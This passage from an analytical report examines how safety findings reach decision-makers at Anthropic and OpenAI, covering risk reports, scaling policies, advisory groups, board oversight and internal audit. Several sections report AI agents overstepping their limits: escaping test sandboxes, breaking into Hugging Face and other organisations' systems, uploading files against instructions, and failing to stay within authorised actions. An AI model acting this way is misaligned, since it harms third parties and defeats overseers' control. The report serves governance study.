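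Two months later, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) rejected the argument behind the second rating in the table, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of the model, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

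This objection was serious, but it concerned the quality of the argument, and a poorly argued conclusion can still be true. Anthropic responded by planning changes to the text. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions with an account of the differences, so readers can see that the criticism improved a document about a model customers were already using.

Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes environments from "very low" to "low" in the August edition. A company that used these reports only to reassure people would have had little reason to do that. But no rule attaches a consequence to the change, so any response to a worse rating depends on the people who approve the report.

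### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in effect since 8 July and sets out how findings reach the company's decision-makers. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer receive the draft with this feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models.

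The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal feedback, but normally only after the two executives have approved the report. The trust is a body of outside trustees who hold no shares in the company.

| | Role in a risk report | Power over a release under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | Criticise the draft | None |
| Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Approve the report | Make the decision |
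| Board | Receives the report and the criticism afterwards | Must approve the report if the case relies heavily on marginal risk |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives the same material, may request an outside review and approves the choice of reviewers | Must also approve the report in that case |

Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. Suppose all developers' models together create a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the chance would be 1.9 per cent without Anthropic's models. The absolute risk is high, but the company could argue that it adds only 0.1 percentage points. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

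This gives a red team an indirect way to send a decision to the board and the trust. If it shows that the absolute risk is high, the executives will probably have to rely on the marginal argument, which requires the consent of both bodies. The February report rated every risk as low or very low, so it should not have needed that consent. This arrangement is weak because the executives approve the ratings that determine whether they need anyone else's approval. An internal reviewer who thinks a rating is too low can put that in writing, and the board and the trust should see it, but the policy does not require anyone to respond.

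Outside review is compulsory in even fewer cases, only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar". Anthropic has gone beyond the requirement by obtaining reviews from METR voluntarily.

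The timing also limits what reviewers can change. Outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes that the outside review will eventually be finished before the board and the trust look at the report. When the company recognises that a model used only by its own staff is significantly more dangerous, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so a warning could arrive after staff have been using the model for weeks.

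Employees who think the company is breaking the policy can report it anonymously through a separate route. At least one of the executives who may receive a report does not answer to the responsible scaling officer, and if the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. These are good protections for someone who has seen a broken rule, but they offer less to a red teamer who thinks the company is about to make a terrible mistake without breaking any rules.

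At least 200 employees also receive the complete risk report. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to it, but they now get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer people can now notice a flaw in the full argument, although 200 is still far more people than most challenge teams have.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

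Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2025 version required the company to give a model stronger protection when it was needed and, if the company could not do so immediately, to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. A red team that proved a model had a dangerous capability could therefore trigger these obligations, regardless of what competitors were doing.

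Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that obligation. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the second standard alone. It has kept a commitment to delay in two situations, both of which involve highly capable models:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
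- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions.

Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer pauses, careless ones may set the pace. That is a real problem, and a promise is a bad one if keeping it makes the world more dangerous. But the new conditions are hard to meet, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Neither condition would apply in a close race between several developers, some careful and some not, which is when a company is most tempted to ignore its red team.

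Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It does sometimes hold back. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that chief executive Dario Amodei answered a critic by listing costly decisions, including delaying the Mythos model. A red team must now persuade the executives to stop, whereas before it could point to a rule.

The old rule was also somewhat flexible. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that neither lapse had created much risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The disclosure was candid and the argument is plausible, but the episode also shows that a company that writes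 its own rules can relax them when they become inconvenient.

Version 3.0 did give findings a larger audience, through the regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap. The company grades itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as hard commitments, though they can still lead to results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system for testing its biological-weapons safeguards almost three months before its own deadline.

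### The trust and the share offering

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and, according to its *Announcements*, began presenting the offer to investors on 10 November 2026. It had released two new models the day before. Investors will be watching the company's release dates from now on, though the timing of these releases does not mean the offering influenced any safety review.

The proposed share structure preserves the trust's main power, which is to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust could already appoint that majority before the offering, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the seven co-founders would together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors would own much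 of the economic value but could not outvote them.

This structure protects a cautious decision from shareholders who want faster releases. The company also warns investors that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The structure gives much less protection against the founders, who include Clark, who sponsors the Frontier Red Team, and Amodei, who decides on releases. If the two disagreed about a finding, the trust would be the main independent check.

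The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to act through the directors it elects, and replacing directors is slow when a release may be days away. A change to the policy in April 2026 gave the trust more practical powers. It can now request an outside review, must approve the choice of reviewers and is entitled to regular briefings. A trustee who finds an unanswered objection in the internal feedback can ask for an outside review without first persuading any executive.

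That depends on the trustees having the time and knowledge to notice. The trust includes Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) stresses their independence from management and investors. The study of American banks counted directors' experience in the industry in a bank's favour. By that standard, the trust might also benefit from members who have built or tested AI models.

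### The pauses of summer 2026

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January.

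Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Pausing them slows the development of new models, so this was a greater sacrifice than holding back a finished product for ten days.

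The findings clearly influenced Anthropic but did not bind it. The company could pause without being in either of the two situations in which it has committed to delay, and it used that freedom, which it had spelled out in April. Other executives, or the same ones under more pressure from a competitor, could have read the same findings and continued training without breaking the policy.

Anthropic looked for these incidents because a competitor had disclosed one, not because of an internal warning. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February risk report. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible about a month after the incident. It did not discover the incident until months later, so its reviewers could not have taken it into account.

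It might not have changed their view. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had tried eight times to abandon the task and seemed to believe that its target was part of the exercise. Anthropic was less worried by this case than by the other three. But a challenge team, like Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit, can only question the evidence it receives.

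Anthropic published its July investigation under the Frontier Red Team's name. The team specialises in cybersecurity testing, so it was qualified to explain what had gone wrong, but it may also have been examining its own work or that of close colleagues. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, and in September Amodei offered to host outside evaluators inside the company.

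## OpenAI: the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee

On paper, more people and groups handle a warning at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, than at Anthropic. Staff test a model, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees the decision. But the chief executive may decide without the group, and the committee doesn't have to review any particular case.

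Two events in 2026 tested these arrangements. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, after earlier signs of similar behaviour. In September, OpenAI held back a new model because of its test results.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage). A model rated Critical would create a new kind of danger.

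The route to a release has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a deeper study, such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory trial.
3. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains.
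4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests better ones.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

The Safeguards Report resembles a safety case, and the Safety Advisory Group's job is to find its weaknesses. However, the group's members are leaders from different departments, and OpenAI's top leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses the chair. A member who repeatedly objects to releases may not be reappointed. The framework tells the group to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable advice for a company that releases models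 often, but it discourages the group from recommending that OpenAI abandon a model.

Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", and leadership can make decisions without its participation. The framework already has a fast track for urgent cases, so a chief executive should not need this exemption to avoid waiting for a committee to meet in an emergency. The exemption also applies when a chief executive simply expects the group to object.

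The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would achieve less than it seems to, because the leaders could still choose more agreeable members. It would be more useful to send every disagreement to the board committee automatically, with the group's recommendation and the chief executive's reasons for rejecting it.

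### What the board committee can do

The committee is potentially the strongest check because it can halt a release under undertakings OpenAI gave to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, declined to tell the Associated Press that autumn whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge its influence.

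The committee also depends on others to know when to act. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the power to demand reports, but does not require the Safety Advisory Group to send it each recommendation that leadership rejects. Anthropic's board and trust do receive the internal criticism of every risk report, although usually after the decision.

Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Employees may also raise concerns about breaches of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company applies it. An employee could therefore report that leaders had ignored a recommendation, but only if she knew to ask for the summary.

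### Which steps are compulsory

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons for the rewrite, the attack in July and tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. The rewrite was late by OpenAI's own standard, because the 2025 framework had said the company expected to update it before any model reached that level.

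OpenAI has since described its new practices in stages. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards for successful attempts. A fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), followed on 18 November. The table compares these announcements with the April 2025 framework.

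| Step | April 2025 framework | Announcements of August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Required for every model the framework covers | Safety review required before staff use a model for practical work, and again before release |
| Review by the Safety Advisory Group | The group's duty for each covered release, but leadership may decide without it | Determinations "may be reviewed" with the group |
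| Oversight by the board committee | Possible for any decision | Possible for any determination |
| Live monitoring of training | No general requirement | Required for reinforcement learning on the most capable models |
| Written safety argument before training continues | No general requirement | "Should be required", according to the September guidelines; OpenAI had begun using safety cases by November |

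The new review before internal use is an improvement because a model can do damage long before anyone plans to sell it. The 2025 framework covered important agents that only OpenAI's staff would use, but it was built mainly around releases.

The words "may be reviewed" could mean that the group now sees only some cases, or they could loosely summarize a duty that still applies. A blog post is weak evidence of a change in the rules. But if OpenAI intends the group to review every important decision, it could easily say so, and its staff would then know when someone had skipped a review.

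The firmest new requirements concern software and computers. Constantin reports that the monitoring system checks every piece of text a model produces, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and uses about 20 per cent more computing power. OpenAI's commitments about who must hear an objection and who must answer it have not become firmer to the same degree.

The September guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to a model's use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

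OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a tester with a worrying result may have to work out which framework applies.

### Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The formal route depends on someone having the time and resources to find the danger. OpenAI has repeatedly created teams to think about long-term risks and then closed them.

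OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to study how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. The company promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised amount and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

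Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also said publicly that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products". Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* recalled this criticism two years later, when the Preparedness team came into question.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised computing power would have been a smaller share of the company's total each year, because it was fixed at 20 per cent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the total then grew fivefold, the share would fall to 4 per cent. The monitoring rule of 2026 happens to involve the same percentage, but nobody has to ask for the computing power, because researchers may not carry out the training without the monitoring. The amount needed for monitoring also grows with the training.

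AGI Readiness was closer to a challenge team. It advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted to publish more freely than he could as an employee. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI closed the team and moved its members elsewhere. Leaving made Brundage more independent, but it also removed an experienced critic from the company's internal discussions.

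OpenAI created Mission Alignment, a small team under Joshua Achiam, in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's mission of ensuring that AI benefits everyone. It was neither a testing team nor a challenge team. The newsletter *Platformer* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its members. Achiam became the company's chief futurist but had left by August.

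OpenAI may have continued the work after these closures, since many of the researchers moved to other teams. But each closure removed a named group with a leader and a publicly stated purpose, which made it harder for outsiders to check whether anyone was still responsible for that purpose.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team was OpenAI's main testing team for catastrophic risks. OpenAI told the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 that it was creating a team for this work. That December, it published a draft of the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). Under the draft, the team would examine the limits of what models could do, run evaluations and write up the results, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

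In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) still described the Preparedness team as the part of the company that identified, forecast and quantified catastrophic risks. Two months later, the decision-making rules in its new framework did not mention the team. They assigned duties to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, but did not assign testing to any particular group. OpenAI could therefore disband the team without changing these rules.

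In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays the report, which linked the change to a restructuring before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity.

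OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had "strong research leaders across cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities", who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) and the technology site The Next Web received the same statement.

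The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) points out that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams are responsible for particular risks. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. The disagreement is mainly about whether several specialists under a head of safety still make up a Preparedness team.

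They have a common manager, so the work is less scattered than the first reports suggested. But the post of head of preparedness appears to no longer exist. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved after about six months to studying AI systems that improve themselves. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left the company during the same weeks, as did Achiam and the ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar. These changes came while OpenAI was dealing with its worst known safety failure.

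### Dispersed specialists or a standing team

There are good reasons to spread testers around a company. A biologist who works beside the engineers building safeguards against biological weapons will see problems early, can help fix them and knows whom to call. A separate team may hear about a model only when it is nearly finished, as most red teamers in China do, or lose its place in routine discussions, as Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit risked doing.

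A standing team has advantages that are easy to lose in a reorganisation. When asked whether a model is safe overall, its head can't refer the question to another department. The team can also compare risks and notice when two moderate ones combine into a serious one. The 2025 framework gives the example of a model that is very good at cyberattacks and can also act for long periods without direction. Such a model could disable the company's means of tracking every other danger, yet a cyber specialist and an expert on autonomous agents, each assessing only their own area, might both report an acceptable risk.

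A specialist inside a product or research team may depend for pay and promotion on a manager who wants to finish the model. At OpenAI the specialists report to the head of safety, which should protect them if she also decides their pay. It would protect them less if she controlled only their safety work and another manager controlled the rest.

For a worst-case warning, it is probably better to spread the testers out but keep a small central team that combines their findings and has its own right to address the board committee. Jain could fill this role if she has the time and that access. The advisory group could also combine the findings, but only if it reviews every major decision, so the unclear November wording matters more than it would have when a single team prepared the reports.

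### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In 2023, before OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, went over his managers' heads because he thought they were ignoring a danger. He wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he first showed the memo to colleagues and some leaders. After a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. He said that the company's leaders were unhappy about this and that the human resources department gave him a formal warning for it.

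OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. By his account, the official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a document about safety and security with three outside researchers. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time. He also said the company told him that it had dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

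Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because it depends on private conversations and on the managers' motives, which may have been mixed. A manager who already resented the memo might have judged the sharing of the document more harshly than if someone else had shared it.

The case is still useful to anyone designing a channel to the board. The memo reached directors, as many warnings never do, but there is no public evidence that it changed a decision. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board and to the new committee. The appointment would fit a growing concern about security, but it came months after the dismissal, and nothing links it to the memo.

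Even if OpenAI's version is right, other employees saw a colleague write to the board and later lose his job, and some will have concluded that writing to the board is dangerous. A company can reduce this fear by making reports to the board part of someone's job. The head of a testing team who must brief directors every quarter doesn't have to decide whether a particular finding is worth risking her career for.

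### The warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press accounts from August give the dates of the attack and the response. Most of the earlier signs became public only in September, when Reuters reported one case and OpenAI disclosed others.

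| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A model under test uploads a file to an outside website and then tries to cite it as a source |
| April 2026 | An agent in a group that had been told to use only local files uploads them to the public internet and sends the others a link |
| Spring 2026 | Agents take over a disused German wiki |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
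| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some reinforcement learning for about two weeks and that its largest planned training run is on hold |

The earlier episodes did little harm, and none was enough to predict that agents would attack a company. Large developers presumably see a lot of strange behaviour in testing, most of which has no serious consequences. Still, in all three cases agents had used outside websites in ways nobody had authorised. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the April group shared files online because it had trouble sharing them locally. In July, according to the evaluator METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged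 messages on an unauthorised board.

It is only partly clear who received these signs. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That explains why it told nobody outside the company, and it may have investigated the matter internally. But the resemblance was itself a reason for concern, because behaviour that recurs after being reported suggests that the first report did not lead to an adequate fix.

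The officials' names and positions would show whether the warning reached people with authority. If they were junior researchers, it did not. If they included the head of safety or members of the advisory group, the warning reached the right level but didn't lead to enough action.

A warning during the attack would have been more useful than any of these, but OpenAI had not switched on the system that might have given one. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. As with Israel's limited intelligence collection on Gaza, people who thought the danger was small did not look hard for evidence that they were wrong.

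The formal review process was also not well suited to catching the problem. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group's review normally began with a planned release or an important internal use. OpenAI could assess a model during development if it forecast a severe risk, but a company that underestimates a model will not make that forecast. The new requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning above a set level of capability is better because it depends less on anyone suspecting a particular model.

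OpenAI began to contain its agents seven days after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI then paused certain tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue, as red teams usually want.

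But the company had changed its mind because of the attack, not because of a red team's warning. The outside investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Some victims also waited a long time to be notified. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

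In September OpenAI set up a clearer route for researchers to report misbehaviour by a model to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. This should help researchers who are unsure whether a strange result matters. The route would be stronger if someone outside that chain also saw the reports the leaders chose not to pursue, because a pattern is most likely to go unnoticed in those.

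The company also stopped work faster the next time. On 20 September a model in training got limited access to the internet through a flaw in the network's settings. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The Control Room helps only after somebody has decided to stop, and most of the delay in July came before that decision.

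### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's testers had two chances to influence a decision about Astra. In August, internal tests suggested that the model might be Critical for cyberattacks. The 2025 framework required the company to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter controls, while some other work continued under monitoring. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and two days later began releasing the model to selected customers with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted. The finding changed the timing and conditions of the release.

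OpenAI took more drastic action on the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back, and gave this as an example of waiting when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

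This is better evidence of influence than most red teams can offer, because there was a planned release, a specific finding and a decision against going ahead. The public accounts leave out the people:

| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Who found the problem? | OpenAI's internal tests revealed it. The testers' names and team are not public. |
| Who argued for holding the model back? | Not known. |
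| Did the Safety Advisory Group recommend it? | Not known. |
| Who decided? | Under the framework, the chief executive or a designated deputy, unless the board committee stepped in. |
| How long will it last? | OpenAI has linked it to meeting its safety standards and has given no date. |

How the finding prevailed can therefore only be inferred. One likely reason is that it was easy to connect to a written standard. The 2025 framework lists claims that a Safeguards Report might include about a model that could cause harm by itself, including that the model consistently follows its instructions. A model that keeps exceeding its authority undermines that claim. Whoever raised the finding could point out that the company could no longer honestly make the claim, without having to persuade executives that a catastrophe was likely.

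Timing probably mattered too. The finding almost exactly matched what had gone wrong in July, and the *Wall Street Journal* report appeared about a week after the escape on 20 September. OpenAI had already stopped training its best models, officials and journalists were examining its conduct, and another incident would have been very damaging. A year earlier, the same test result might have led only to a footnote in the document published with a release.

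The decision also cost OpenAI less than cancelling a first release would have, because it could continue to sell GPT-6 Astra while it worked on the successor. A red team will find it harder to stop a model when the company has nothing comparable to sell and a competitor has just released a better one. The planned sale of shares will add to the commercial pressure, and at OpenAI the people who feel that pressure most directly also appoint the Safety Advisory Group.

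## Auditors and evaluators outside the chain of command

The people who review safety inside Anthropic and OpenAI all ultimately work for the executives who decide on releases. Companies in older industries also have auditors who report to the board. In autumn 2026, both developers agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Auditors and evaluators can rarely stop a release, but they can inform people whom the chief executive does not manage.

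### The three lines model

Companies often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called lines. The first line builds and sells the product and owns the risks that come with it. The second line consists of risk specialists who help, monitor and challenge the first. A bank's chief risk officer normally belongs to this line. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and stays out of daily operations. Most listed companies use this model, and it is especially popular in finance, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023).

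A red team could sit in any of the three lines. Suppose the team concludes that its company's test for biological weapons is too weak to detect a dangerous model.

A first-line red team works for the managers who build the model. It can improve a test within days, but those managers decide whether anyone else learns that the test's earlier results were unreliable.

In the second line, the team belongs to a separate risk function and can demand a new test and take a dispute to the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team do roughly this job. They are somewhat independent of the engineers but still answer to management.

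In the third line, the team would find out who approved the test, whether anyone objected and what happened to the objection, and then tell the board, without redoing the test. This gives the team the most independence but the least chance to help. Auditors can't credibly audit a safeguard they designed, and they may arrive when the model is already on sale.

A worst-case team therefore fits best in the second line, where it can argue against a plan before anyone has approved it. Internal audit can then check whether managers responded to its objections.

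### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "internal audit" in its strict corporate sense. The Anthropic employees who criticise a draft risk report do audit it from inside the company, but they are not an internal audit function in that sense, because two executives receive their criticism before the board does.

Schuett argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers have trouble measuring them, and that a released model is hard to control. Much therefore depends on how well a developer manages risk, which a board can't easily judge if it hears about it only from management. He expects internal auditors to find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

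He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance. These studies report associations, so they have the same weakness as the bank studies, and none concerns a frontier AI developer.

Schuett also names three limits. Internal audit adds friction, senior managers can capture it, and its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Capture is the most serious limit for a red team. If the chief executive can influence the head of audit's budget, bonus or reappointment, the reporting line to the board is mostly a formality. The third limit also matters because few auditors can tell a good test of a model's abilities from a poor one.

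### How a developer could build one

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turn the idea into practical choices. Their main one is what to audit:

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly the results go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful output | Quickly | High |
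| Systems | Access controls, monitoring, security and response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation and the power to override | Slowly | Low |

Gomez and colleagues consider a combination of all three the most resilient option, but also the most expensive. A developer starting from nothing could reasonably begin with governance. For example, an auditor could count how often OpenAI's leadership had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice and report the number to the board committee. But an audit of governance alone could approve an excellent escalation process even if the test results being escalated were worthless.

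To address the skills shortage, Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The head can handle the most sensitive information, while each specialist sees only part of it. This reduces the risk of leaks, but a specialist who sees only one part may miss a danger that arises from several parts combined.

Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss about three releases between visits. More frequent audits would catch problems sooner but take more of the safety staff's time, so Gomez and colleagues suggest different intervals for different subjects. Escalation rules may need checking only once a year, whereas a test for dangerous abilities can become obsolete with the next model.

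Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for checking their risk management and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does it.

### What twelve companies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published frameworks of 12 companies for the organisation SaferAI. They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0 on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100 for an exemplary commitment, and the wording "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest weighted average, at 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18 per cent.

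The results on oversight show how differently the best-known companies approach it:

| Score (%) | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit | Oversight body besides the board | All governance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 90 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 35 |
| Microsoft | 10 or less | 50 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| xAI | 10 or less | 10 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
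| Meta | 10 or less | 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 or less | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

OpenAI has a strong board committee but promises no internal audit, so the committee depends largely on what managers tell it. Microsoft's framework, by contrast, falls under the company's ordinary internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. Anthropic scored high for external audit, but the yearly outside review it promised covered procedure and not whether the safeguards worked.

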